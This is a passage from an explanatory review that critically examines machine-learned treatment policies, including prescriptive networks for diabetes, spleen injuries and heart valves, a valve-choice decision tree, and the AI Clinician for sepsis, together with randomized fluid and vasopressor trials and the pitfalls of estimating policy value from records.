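| Causal forest | +2.5%, 0.59 | −4.8%, 0.78 | −4.8%, 0.25 | +98.7%, 1.00 |
| Optimal policy tree | +1.7%, 0.75 | +16.4%, 0.38 | +10.8%, 0.12 | +106.6%, 1.02 |
| Prescriptive network | +4.0%, 0.49 | +20.5%, 0.52 | +10.2%, 0.16 | +110.9%, 1.44 |
| Mirrored tree | +3.9%, 0.49 | +15.7%, 0.51 | +10.2%, 0.14 | +110.2%, 1.44 |

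Bertsimas and colleagues expected the network to depart further from recorded treatment than the other methods because it usually had the highest gain. They concluded that its distance from recorded treatment was comparable to the other methods'. That conclusion is fair for diabetes and REBOA, but for spleen injuries the network's distance was 38% greater than the policy tree's, and for groceries it was about 40% greater than that of any of the three established methods.

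In the REBOA results, a policy could achieve a large estimated gain without switching many patients. There are only two treatment options, so the distance from clinicians' decisions is the share of patients switched. The three methods that switched 12% to 16% of patients had estimated gains of 10% to 11%. The causal forest switched 25% and raised estimated deaths by 4.8%, and regress and compare switched 28% and raised them by 17.8%.

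But this is weaker evidence than five separate methods would provide. The three successful methods are closely related, because the mirrored tree is a copy of the network and the policy tree has the same training goal as the network. All three were also trained on doubly robust estimates, the same kind that Bertsimas and colleagues used to score every method. A method with a different target would be at a disadvantage even if its prescriptions were equally good for patients.

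The worst REBOA result also varied widely across the five splits, with a standard deviation of 27.9 percentage points. Regress and compare always gives the same prescriptions when rerun on the same split, so its 25 models are effectively five. On average, these five used 70% of the available options. Since there were only two options, three of the five models must each have prescribed the same thing to every patient. The published spread of prescriptions also implies that the models did not all agree for more than four patients in five. These figures are consistent with a method that withheld the balloon from nearly everyone in most splits and prescribed it to nearly everyone in another. An average distance of 0.28 over such models doesn't describe any single policy that a hospital could adopt.

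In the grocery dataset, the method that departed most from the recorded prices also had the highest estimated gains. It was estimated to more than double strawberry revenue, but that estimate comes from the direct method, which does not use real outcomes to correct its estimates. The example tree fitted to the network used three prices, charging the lower ones to poorer households and $5 to more financially secure ones. A shop could test these prices in a few weeks at little risk, so a large departure from past prices matters less than a large departure from past surgical decisions.

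### A close match with very few treatments

Bertsimas and colleagues' second check, the share of available treatments used, is less reassuring for diabetes. The network used only 16.6% of the treatments, compared with 59.4% for the policy tree and 99.7% for the causal forest. These percentages are consistent with a list of 13 drug combinations, in which case each network used about two on average. The printed part of the example tree for diabetes also contains only two prescriptions, one of which is metformin alone.

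The network still had the second-lowest distance among the four separately trained methods. This can happen because the mean absolute difference tends to be smaller for prescriptions near the middle of the recorded range. If every patient must get the same dose, for example, the median recorded dose gives the smallest average distance. A policy that puts nearly all patients on one or two moderate regimens can therefore look closer to recorded practice than one that varies treatment as much as doctors do.

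The two measures give conflicting results here, and the share of treatments used is more worrying for anyone who wants individualised care. The estimated 4.0% improvement in haemoglobin A1c, a fall of about 0.3 percentage points for a patient at 8.5%, is too small to resolve the conflict.

### What a distance of 0.52 means for injured spleens

For spleen injuries, the network's estimated gain was 20.5% at a distance of 0.52, and the policy tree's was 16.4% at 0.38. These distances don't establish whether the network's extra gain required switching more patients, because a switch on the scale of 0, 1 and 2 can be one step or two. The network switched between 26% of patients, if every switch was two steps, and 52%, if every switch was one step. The range for the policy tree is 19% to 38%, so the network may have switched fewer patients than the tree.

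The numbers assigned to the treatments are also unclear. The preprint's text describes an order of severity, but its appendix codes splenectomy as 1 and angioembolization as 2, and neither specifies which coding was used to calculate the distance.

The choice of how to number the treatments could nearly double the measured distance. Suppose a policy moves 24% of patients from observation to embolization and another 4% from splenectomy to embolization. If the treatments are numbered in order of severity, each change is one step, and the distance is 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28. With the appendix's numbering, the move from observation to embolization counts as two steps, and the distance is 2 × 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.52. The prescriptions and the 28% switch rate are the same in both cases.

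The example tree never prescribes splenectomy, which an average distance cannot show. In the earlier example of ten spleen patients, three had their spleens removed. A rule that gave those three embolization and kept the recorded treatment for the other seven would have a distance of 0.3, less than the 0.4 of rules A, B and C, even though it would never prescribe splenectomy. A surgeon would want to know that before looking at any average.

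Mirrored trees matched about 92% of the networks' spleen prescriptions, so this tree could have dropped an operation that its network prescribed for only a few patients. But between seven and 14 of the 25 networks did leave out at least one treatment, because they used an average of 81.3% of the three options, which comes to 14 omissions in total. The preprint doesn't identify the missing treatments.

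Confounding could produce this result. Surgeons tend to remove a spleen when a patient is losing blood fast or when other treatments have failed, and such patients die more often. The dataset includes blood pressure, the grade of the injury and a score for consciousness, which allow some adjustment. If the sickest patients differed in ways these measures don't capture, splenectomy would still look deadlier than it is, and a policy trained to reduce estimated deaths would avoid it. The 20.5% gain would then include deaths counted as prevented because the policy withheld an operation that some patients needed.

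### Heart valves: one policy, two very different gains

In transcatheter aortic valve replacement, doctors insert a new heart valve through a blood vessel instead of opening the chest. The two main types are the balloon-expanded Edwards Sapien and the self-expanding Medtronic Evolut. Some patients need a permanent pacemaker afterwards, and the network's task was to choose the valve that made this less likely.

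Bertsimas and colleagues trained one set of networks on tabular data alone and another on tabular data plus notes. They estimated each set's gain twice, once with outcome models fitted without the notes and once with models fitted with them. They did the same for the liver injuries.

| Network | Patients switched | Gain, outcome models without notes | Gain, outcome models with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
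| Heart valves, trained without notes | 46% | 3.4% ± 5.1 | 20.5% ± 3.9 |
| Heart valves, trained with notes | 61% | 8.7% ± 6.8 | 32.2% ± 7.5 |
| Liver injuries, trained without notes | 36% | 16.3% ± 10.1 | 25.3% ± 5.1 |
| Liver injuries, trained with notes | 38% | 32.5% ± 12.4 | 40.3% ± 14.7 |

With two valves to choose from, the networks prescribed a different one from the doctors for 61% of patients. A coin toss would do so for half on average, whatever the doctors had chosen, so the networks disagreed with the doctors more often than chance would. Bertsimas and colleagues call the shift considerable and relate it to the higher gain.

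The size of that gain depends mostly on the outcome models used to estimate it. For the same prescriptions, the estimated reduction in pacemakers is 32% with one set of models and 9% with the other. Giving the notes to the network raised the estimated gain by 5 or 12 percentage points, while giving them to the outcome models raised it by 17 or 23 points, even for networks that had never used the notes.

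The difference has two plausible explanations. The notes may describe anatomical details that the tabular data miss, so models that include them may correct for more confounding. Or the 32 additional inputs may lead models fitted to only about a thousand test patients to find patterns that are not real. Which figure to believe depends on which explanation is right, and this cannot be checked directly in the records because no patient received both valves. The preprint's abstract gives the 32%.

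The valve prescriptions also depended heavily on which model made them. Bertsimas and colleagues measured stability by computing the standard deviation of the 25 models' prescriptions for each patient, then averaging over patients. With two options, the standard deviation is 0 when all 25 models agree and about 0.5 when they split as evenly as possible. The average for the valve networks trained with notes was 0.42, the value for a patient to whom 19 models prescribe one valve and six prescribe the other. This implies that two of these networks, picked at random, would disagree on at least 36% of patients. Bertsimas and colleagues describe the networks as relatively consistent, but that description fits their REBOA networks, which averaged 0.07, better than the valve networks.

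The mirrored trees add to this doubt. For the valve networks trained with notes, the trees matched only 76% of the prescriptions, yet their estimated gain was slightly higher than the networks', at 34.5%. Changing the valve for about a quarter of the patients seems to have made almost no difference to the estimate. The data may support the claim that some patients would do better with the other valve but not be enough to identify those patients.

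Bertsimas and colleagues published a journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, with different headline gains from the preprint. The gain for heart valves rose from 32% to over 40%, while the gain for liver injuries fell from over 40% to 25%. The abstract now describes the gains as improvements in "estimated outcome rewards", whereas the preprint described them as reductions in complication and death rates. The new wording is more accurate because doubly robust estimates for individual patients are not rates.

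### A valve policy whose evidence can be counted

Members of the same group returned to the valve choice in *Towards Optimal Valve Prescription for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement (TAVR) Surgery* (Paschalidis, Stoumpou and colleagues, 2025), using records of 1,779 patients from a hospital network in Connecticut. Their readable decision tree sorts patients into six groups by features such as existing faults in the heart's electrical conduction, and prescribes one valve to each group. They report how many patients in each group received each valve and how many needed a pacemaker, so readers can work out how often the prescriptions differ from clinicians' choices and how much data supports each prescription.

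The tree would change the valve for 770 of the 1,779 patients, or 43%. Of these, 469 would move from Sapien to Evolut and 301 from Evolut to Sapien. Because the moves partly cancel, the share of patients with an Evolut would rise only from 27% to 36%. A hospital's valve orders would therefore show only a modest change and understate how many patients were treated differently.

To estimate the gain, Paschalidis and colleagues assume that switched patients would need pacemakers as often as patients in the same group who did receive the prescribed valve. Across all patients, the estimated pacemaker rate falls from 14.05% to 10.32%, a reduction of 26.5%, the figure in their abstract. That figure includes the patients used to train the tree, for whom the reduction was 34.7%. In the test half, the reduction was 21.5% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 38%), or 16.9% (about 4% to 28%) with doubly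 robust estimates.

Even the test figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because Paschalidis and colleagues used them to help choose the tree. They trained trees on 20 different splits, kept three based on the test results, and chose the one that best fitted medical knowledge. In two of the six groups, the chosen tree prescribes the valve that did worse among the test patients, though both groups are small.

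The group counts show that the evidence supports some switches better than others. In the largest group, the tree prescribes a Sapien for all 993 patients. Of the 733 who got one, 8.3% needed a pacemaker, compared with 15.4% of the 260 who got an Evolut. This part of the policy has good support because hundreds of similar patients had a Sapien.

Another group has only 171 patients but accounts for about 40% of the total estimated gain. In this group, 36% of the 142 patients who received a Sapien needed a pacemaker, compared with five of the 29 (17%) who received an Evolut. The tree would switch the 142 to an Evolut based on the results of those 29. If ten of the 29 had needed a pacemaker, the advantage would have almost disappeared.

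Paschalidis and colleagues also tried the tree on 151 patients from a hospital in Greece and report a 16.6% reduction in the pacemaker rate, from 6.62% to 5.52%. Among 151 patients, that is a difference of fewer than two pacemakers. In the largest group, Sapien patients did better, as in the American data, but there are too few Greek patients to confirm much else. The researchers warn that unrecorded factors could explain the link between valve and pacemaker, and they call for a randomized trial.

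The Connecticut figures also help in judging the neural network. If 14% of the network's patients needed a pacemaker, a 32% reduction would prevent about 4.5 pacemakers per 100 patients, and a 9% reduction about 1.2. Since 61 of the 100 would get a different valve, the network would change about 14 valves for each pacemaker prevented if the reduction were 32%, and about 51 if it were 9%. The tree would change 14 or 18 valves per pacemaker prevented on its test patients, depending on the method. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different patients, but the neural network has no clear advantage even though it uses far more information. The choice of valve also affects other outcomes, so a change that spares one patient in 51 a pacemaker could easily do more harm than good if the prescribed valve were slightly worse in some other respect.

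### Gaps in the published calculations

In their preprint, Bertsimas and colleagues computed gain only on the test half of the data, but distance on all of it, including the patients used for training. An overall distance of 0.52 could be the average of 0.60 on the training half and 0.44 on the test half, or the reverse. Policies often behave differently on patients they were fitted to, so a reader can't tell exactly how far the prescriptions departed from clinicians' decisions for the patients on whom gain was measured.

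The printed formula for gain also can't be the one behind the tables:

gain = sum of |estimate(*i*, prescribed) − estimate(*i*, recorded)| / sum of estimate(*i*, recorded)

The vertical bars make every difference positive, so a switch that raised a patient's estimated risk would count as an improvement, and a policy could increase its gain just by switching more people. The tables contain negative gains, so the calculation must have kept the signs. The bars are probably a misprint, but anyone who reuses the formula as printed will count departures from recorded treatment as gains whether or not they help.

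Even with the signs restored, the denominator can differ from the number of bad outcomes that occurred, because it is the sum of the doubly robust estimates for the recorded treatments. In the pneumonia example, one patient died, but these estimates add up to 0.57 deaths. Sending everyone home would supposedly prevent the same 0.57 deaths, so the formula gives a gain of 100%. Measured against the one real death, the gain would be 57%. The gap closes when the outcome models are accurate, but readers cannot tell how large it is from a published percentage alone. Publishing the estimated number of deaths under each policy, next to the real number, would let them check.

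### Proposed controls

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest two ways to limit how many patients a network switches to a different treatment. A hospital could set a maximum number of switches and accept only models that stay below it on held-out data, or it could add a penalty for switches to the training loss. The penalty would discourage the network from switching a patient for a tiny estimated advantage.

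They also suggest two ways to make a network use more of the available treatments. One is dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training and, in their experience, leads it to prescribe a wider range of options. The other is to give each treatment its own probability threshold, so that the overall mix of prescriptions matches a target set in advance. Either method could bring splenectomy back into a policy that had dropped it, but wouldn't ensure that the right patients get it.

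The limits on switching are more promising, but the preprint gives no results for a network trained with a penalty or selected with a threshold. The heart valve data would be a good test of these limits. If most of the estimated gain remained when the network could switch only 15% of patients, doctors could review a short list of cases with the strongest evidence. If the gain shrank in proportion to the number of switches, it would depend on many small estimated advantages, which a different outcome model is most likely to reverse.

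## The AI Clinician and its doses for sepsis

The prescriptive networks choose one treatment per patient, such as a type of heart valve, but doctors treating sepsis choose again every few hours, and the dose matters as much as the drug. In sepsis, blood pressure can fall too low to supply the organs, so besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids, which add volume to the blood, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes the traditional sequence. Doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg and give fluids until the patient stops improving, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram (2.4 litres for an 80-kilogram patient). If the patient is still in shock, they add vasopressors.

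Both treatments can do harm. Excess fluid collects in the lungs and other organs, and too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. Specialists still disagree about how to balance the two.

### A dose every four hours

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a reinforcement-learning system for treating sepsis in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital, using 80% for training and the rest to choose among candidate models. They then tested the chosen model on 79,073 admissions from a separate database covering 128 intensive-care units.

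The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's data into four-hour steps, with 48 variables at each step. A clustering algorithm grouped similar steps into 750 patient states. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, including zero, giving 25 possible combinations.

For each state and dose combination, the researchers then counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, left the unit or died. They assigned a reward of +100 for surviving 90 days and a penalty of −100 for death. The algorithm worked back from these rewards to find the combination with the best expected result in each state. Suppose patients in one state who got little fluid mostly moved to states from which 90% survived, while those who got a lot mostly moved to states from which 80% survived. The policy would then prescribe little fluid for everyone in that state.

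The policy bases each dose only on the patient's current state. Habli and colleagues point out that it could therefore recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, against usual practice. It also relies on hospital records, which cannot capture the fluid a patient loses through sweat and breathing, so it might suggest more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded with fluid.

To keep the policy close to familiar practice, Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training data. That is a low threshold, because the average state contained about 260 steps, and five is only 2% of them. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics published the following year, gives a better measure of support. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors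 had chosen the prescribed combination more than 5% of the time. But with 25 combinations, doctors choosing at random would pick each one 4% of the time, so 5% is weak evidence of common practice. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen the prescribed combination 5% of the time or less.

### Less fluid and more vasopressor

On average, the policy prescribed less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given in the test admissions. Patients had been on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%, mostly with low doses.

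Komorowski and colleagues counted a vasopressor dose as a match if it differed from the prescribed dose by no more than 0.02 micrograms per kilogram per minute or 10%, whichever was smaller. Doctors and the AI Clinician matched on vasopressors 58% of the time. They matched on fluids 36% of the time, with a margin of 10 millilitres an hour or 10%.

The 58% match rate for vasopressor doses is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the matches must be steps on which doctors gave no vasopressor and the policy prescribed none. When the doses differed, doctors had given less than the policy prescribed 75% of the time, or on about 32% of all steps. The policy prescribed a vasopressor on only about 30% of steps. These two figures are slightly inconsistent, but they imply that almost every time the policy prescribed a vasopressor, the patient had received a smaller dose or none.

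The AI Clinician's policy would have given less fluid in total than doctors did, but it would have given many patients more. When the doses differed, doctors had given more than the policy recommended about as often as they had given less.

Komorowski and colleagues used a form of importance sampling to estimate the value of these changes. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 to +100. They reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the policy's.

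An average value of 84.5 would mean that nearly all patients survived. The calculation reduces the final reward by 1% for each step after the first. For a patient with 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, survival is therefore worth 100 × 0.99¹³, or 87.8, and death is worth −87.8. An average of 84.5 would require about 98% of such patients to survive, and essentially all patients with the full 18 steps. In the test database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital. Adjusting the doses of two old treatments is very unlikely to prevent nearly all of those deaths, so the estimate was probably far too high, even if the policy was an improvement.

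### The critique and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues argued in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (February 2019) that the evidence did not support the claims made for the AI Clinician and that using it on patients could cause great harm.

Their best argument came from the original paper's results. Komorowski and colleagues had also estimated the value of never giving either drug, and in most of their 500 candidate models this "zero-drug" policy scored higher than the clinicians' decisions, a conclusion no doctor would accept. The 2019 reply explains that this estimate uses only patients who received neither drug, and these are the healthiest. It adds that the AI Clinician cannot be benefiting from this, because it prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do.

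The explanation is probably right, but it implies that the method can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors' own. The AI Clinician prescribes more vasopressor than the doctors did, so it is not a zero-drug policy. But its score also comes mainly from patients who happened to receive doses similar to those it recommends, and these patients may not have been typical. Jeter and colleagues make the related complaint that a policy can avoid being evaluated on difficult cases by choosing different treatments from the doctors'. The reply accepts that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ, whichever of them was right.

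Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps, which could explain part of the policy's preference for vasopressors. These drugs act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can plunge and then recover on a vasopressor within four hours. The data for that step may then show a normal average pressure together with a vasopressor, and the algorithm could learn that patients with normal pressure do well on the drug. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse and said later versions might use shorter steps. They defended the wider use of vasopressors, citing a small trial in which starting early helped to control shock.

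Another part of the critique is much weaker. Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the system from 5,366 patients who had received both drugs, using one-hour steps. They showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 for hours while their version recommended no treatment. As the reply points out, this was a different model trained on different patients, and one patient proves little. The patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with hardly any increase in vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances missing from the records.

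The two groups also disagreed about what clinicians' choices can show. Jeter and colleagues noted that nearly two-thirds of the patients had never received a vasopressor, and concluded that those patients did not need the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this treats doctors as the gold standard, when an algorithm might find useful treatment patterns that are new or infrequent. The objection is reasonable but fits poorly with their argument that the system is safe because its policy is limited to doses that doctors give fairly often.

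In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged that the original paper averaged signed dose gaps, which can cancel out over a patient's stay. When they added up the absolute gaps instead, the relationship between dose gap and mortality looked different. They described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### Four hazardous choices

Some treatment decisions in sepsis look dangerous whatever the best policy is. Several of the AI Clinician's developers used this idea to examine its safety without estimating survival. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinical experts to define four hazards, two of giving too little treatment and two of giving too much. They counted how often clinicians had made each hazardous choice among 984,269 time points in the Boston data. Pressures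 in the table are in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | Time points with this condition | Clinicians made the hazardous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor level | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
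| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already accumulated | Highest fluid level | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

The original AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians in three of the four situations. The exception was withholding fluid from patients with low arterial and low venous pressure, where the difference was not statistically significant. In total, Festor and colleagues report 21,489 hazardous choices by clinicians and 20,079 by the AI Clinician, a reduction of between 6% and 7%. (The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the printed total. Some time points may have met two definitions, or the total may contain a slip, in which case the reduction would be about 11%.)

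Festor and colleagues then trained a new version with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice. It made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12% fewer than the total reported for clinicians, and prescribed low-dose vasopressors more often. That is still a lot for a policy trained to avoid them. If the new version also gives the same prescription to everyone in a state, some of these choices may occur because a state can include both patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low and others whose pressure is slightly higher. Since the hazards are defined by measured values, a hospital could also program the software to block those choices outright.

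The estimated value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the new one and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues conclude that safety improved without much loss of performance, and note that the penalties themselves would lower the value. I put little weight on any of these values because, on the 2018 scale, a value of 0 would mean that about as many of the clinicians' patients died as survived, yet 90-day mortality in the 2018 Boston data was 19%.

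The counts are more useful because they show that how far a policy departs from clinicians' decisions is different from how dangerous it is. A policy that copied every recorded dose would not depart from those decisions at all, but it would repeat every hazardous choice, including leaving very low blood pressure essentially untreated more than half the time. A policy that avoided all the hazardous choices and changed nothing else would differ from clinicians at about 2% of time points.

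In the 2018 test data, the AI Clinician differed from doctors on 42% of vasopressor doses and 64% of fluid doses. By the printed totals for the Boston data, it made only about one-fifteenth fewer hazardous choices than doctors did. Most of its departures must therefore concern situations outside the four hazards, and checking for them can't show whether those departures would help or hurt patients.

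Whether a given departure is safer or riskier also depends on the patient. Prescribing less fluid helps to protect a patient who has already accumulated more than ten litres, but it is wrong for a patient whose circulation is short of fluid. A shortage of circulating fluid was the only situation in which the AI Clinician had no clear advantage over doctors.

Not every choice that Festor and colleagues labelled hazardous was a mistake. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), so they may have judged that those patients could tolerate it. Some patients were probably near the end of life, despite efforts to exclude them. Others may have needed unusually high blood pressure, as some do after bleeding around the brain. Festor and colleagues compared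 how often doctors and policies broke four sensible rules, but did not check what happened to the patients after each choice, so their study does not show how much harm resulted.

### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Randomized trials can test the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice. If doctors usually give too much fluid and start vasopressors too late, patients randomly assigned to less fluid and earlier vasopressors should do better.

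In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues cited the small CLASSIC feasibility trial of 2016, in which patient outcomes all leaned in favour of fluid restriction. The full CLASSIC trial, published after the reply, in 2022, did not confirm this. It enrolled 1,554 patients already in intensive care with septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with persistently low blood pressure. After 90 days, 42.3% of patients on restricted fluids had died, compared with 42.1% on standard treatment.

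CLOVERS tested the idea earlier in the illness, in 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis. One group got less fluid and earlier vasopressors, and the other got more fluid first. 2 Minute Medicine's *Early restrictive fluid management does not reduce mortality in sepsis induced hypotension* reports no difference in 90-day mortality. By day 90, 14.0% of the restricted group and 14.9% of the liberal group had died before going home from hospital.

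The newest trial, ARISE FLUIDS, comes closest to the AI Clinician's overall pattern. In *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) report randomizing 1,000 emergency patients at 51 sites in three countries and analysing 963 of them. All had raised lactate and still had low blood pressure after at least a litre of fluid. In the vasopressor group, doctors stopped routine fluids and started a vasopressor immediately, giving small extra amounts of fluid if needed. In the fluids group, they gave as much as another litre in the first hour and added vasopressors later if necessary.

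| Result | Vasopressor group | Fluids group |
|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in the first 24 hours | 1,140 mL | 2,248 mL |
| Received a vasopressor in the first 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median time to first vasopressor | 0.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, up to day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Died within 90 days | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.6% | 5.0% |

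The two approaches produced the same number of days alive and out of hospital, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 days either way. The result for deaths is less certain, with a relative risk of 1.14 and an interval from 0.85 to 1.54. Given the fluids group's death rate, that range is equivalent to between about two fewer and about eight more deaths per 100 patients in the vasopressor group. An intensive-care specialist commenting on the trial by Peake and colleagues called it underpowered for mortality and thought that starting with fluids might still be safer. The difference in pulmonary oedema favours the vasopressor group, but doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting and may have reported the condition more readily in the fluids group.

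These trials tested general strategies, not the AI Clinician's individual doses, so they cannot show whether those doses would help. Less fluid could help some patients and harm others even when the average effect is near zero, and a policy that could tell these patients apart might do better than either strategy. ARISE FLUIDS found no clear sign of such differences when it compared patients by age, sex, lactate, severity of illness, source of infection and fluid already received. But these comparisons were exploratory and examined one factor at a time, while the AI Clinician combines 48 variables.

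The trials also enrolled people whose blood pressure was already low, whereas Komorowski and colleagues say the AI Clinician's low-dose vasopressor strategy applies to sepsis of any severity. Giving vasopressors to patients who are not in shock may be the AI Clinician's most radical departure from practice, and none of the three trials tested it. ARISE FLUIDS also controlled treatment for at most 24 hours, while the AI Clinician's data cover up to 72 hours.

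The trials make it unlikely that a general shift towards less fluid and earlier vasopressors has a large benefit. Even at the favourable end of the ARISE FLUIDS interval, the vasopressor strategy would prevent about two deaths per 100 patients, compared with the 14 or so implied by the AI Clinician's estimated value. Nearly all of that estimated gain would have to come from matching doses to individual patients or from error in the estimate. Error seems more likely, given the same method's estimate for the zero-drug policy. The trials also offer some reassurance about safety, since the shift did not cause obvious harm across a whole group of patients, although a moderate increase in deaths remains possible.

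### From records to the bedside

In 2020, Habli and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician was still being evaluated on past data, with no one following its advice, though its developers envisaged prospective trials. Two years later, Festor and colleagues still wanted more tests on past records before any field tests. Other researchers have shown its recommendations to doctors. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied intensive-care clinicians using an interface built on the system, and *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* presented its doses to physicians in 24 patient scenarios. Such experiments measure how advice changes doctors' decisions, not whether patients live longer. In July 2026, the critical-care newsletter *From Average to Individual* reported that almost no machine-learned treatment rules for intensive care had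 been tested in a prospective trial.

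## The 2018 re-examination of sepsis policies and the mortality curve

Without trials, researchers have to estimate from old records how well a sepsis policy would work. In 2018, the year the AI Clinician appeared, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, examined how far such estimates can be trusted. They used a similar set-up, with 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 47 features summarised every four hours, and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They trained policies with standard methods, then looked for ways that standard tests could make a bad policy look good.

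### Policies shaped by missing data

One of these policies tended to give minimal treatment to the patients with the worst organ failure because it had too few untreated patients to learn from. A hypothetical example shows how two patients can be enough to cause this. Suppose 200 patients have very high SOFA scores. Doctors treat 198 of them aggressively, and 99 die. The other two get almost no treatment, perhaps because their charts are incomplete, and both survive. The estimated survival is then 50% with aggressive treatment and 100% with minimal treatment, so the algorithm prescribes minimal treatment for everyone in that condition. If those two patients had died, it would have prescribed aggressive treatment.

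Leaving out a treatment option can also distort a policy. When Gottesman and colleagues let an algorithm decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it recommended the tube noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and the tube was the only treatment it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the algorithm could also choose fluids and vasopressors. A large departure from clinicians' decisions can therefore result from which treatments the researchers included.

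### How matching patients disappear

The weight that importance sampling gives each patient can be written as:

weight(*i*) = product over steps *t* of policy(recorded treatment at *t*) / clinicians(recorded treatment at *t*)

Both probabilities are for a patient in the same condition as patient *i* at step *t*. If the policy assigns only one treatment to each condition, a single mismatch with the clinicians' recorded treatment makes the whole product 0, and the patient contributes nothing to the estimate.

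The table shows how many of the 3,855 patients in the test set would have treatment that matched the policy at every step of their stay. We assume that the doctor and the policy match on a fixed share of steps, and that a match at one step doesn't make a match at the next more likely.

| Share of steps that match | Stay of 1 step | Stay of 4 steps | Stay of 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,084 | 1,579 | 212 |
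| 60% | 2,313 | 500 | 5 |
| 40% | 1,542 | 99 | 0 |

Gottesman and colleagues repeated their analysis on 50 random splits of the patients. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero under the learned policy, so the estimate for that policy came from fewer than 1% of them. These 25 had stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, about 15 hours, while the average stay in the data was 13 steps, or a little over two days.

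Gottesman and colleagues then tried a policy that always gives the treatment doctors most often chose for patients in the same condition. No policy that names a single treatment can be closer to usual practice. Even so, only 167 patients counted toward the evaluation, and their stays averaged six steps. Doctors vary in how they treat similar patients, so over many steps nearly every patient gets an uncommon dose at least once. Staying close to usual practice helps with evaluation, but most of the problem remains when treatment is a long series of decisions.

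The figure of 25 also overstates how much data supports the estimate, because it counts every patient with a weight above zero equally. Suppose doctors chose the matching dose half the time at each step. A patient with four matched steps would have a weight of 2⁴, or 16, while one with 13 matched steps would have a weight of 2¹³, or 8,192. If 24 of the 25 patients had four steps and one had 13, that one patient would have 96% of the total weight, and the policy's estimated value would depend almost entirely on whether that patient lived.

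The weights in the real data were at least this bad. The true value of any policy had to lie between −100 (everyone dies) and +100 (everyone survives), but the basic estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude. Dividing by the sum of the weights brings the estimate back into the possible range but introduces some bias. Gottesman and colleagues used this correction but warned that the extreme uncorrected values were a sign that the corrected ones may be unreliable too. They advise researchers to always examine the weights and to consider policies that give several treatments a realistic probability. Such policies keep more patients in the calculation and leave the doctor to choose among the suggested treatments.

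### Why "never treat" looked best

Gottesman and colleagues compared the learned policy with the doctors' own policy, random dosing, and a policy of never giving either drug. The no-drug policy scored best under one form of importance sampling.

The cause is the same selection of healthier, untreated patients that had favoured the AI Clinician's zero-drug policy. The weights should correct for this by counting each of the rare, very ill untreated patients many times. But the correction fails if there are no such patients, or if the algorithm groups them with healthier ones.

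A second method, which adds a model of how patients respond, favoured the learned policy instead, but the model's estimates were far too high. In this study a reward lost 5% of its value at each step, so a policy under which every patient survived an average stay would have a value of about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time. Even with the model, the typical values of the four policies were close together and varied widely between splits, and Gottesman and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about which was best.

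Later work found the same instability on a larger scale. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis records, varying the evaluation method and the definition of a good outcome. The ranking of the algorithms changed with these choices, and in some cases random treatment scored higher than the learned policies. Many earlier studies had not included a random policy, so their readers could not have noticed this problem.

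### The same method, run again

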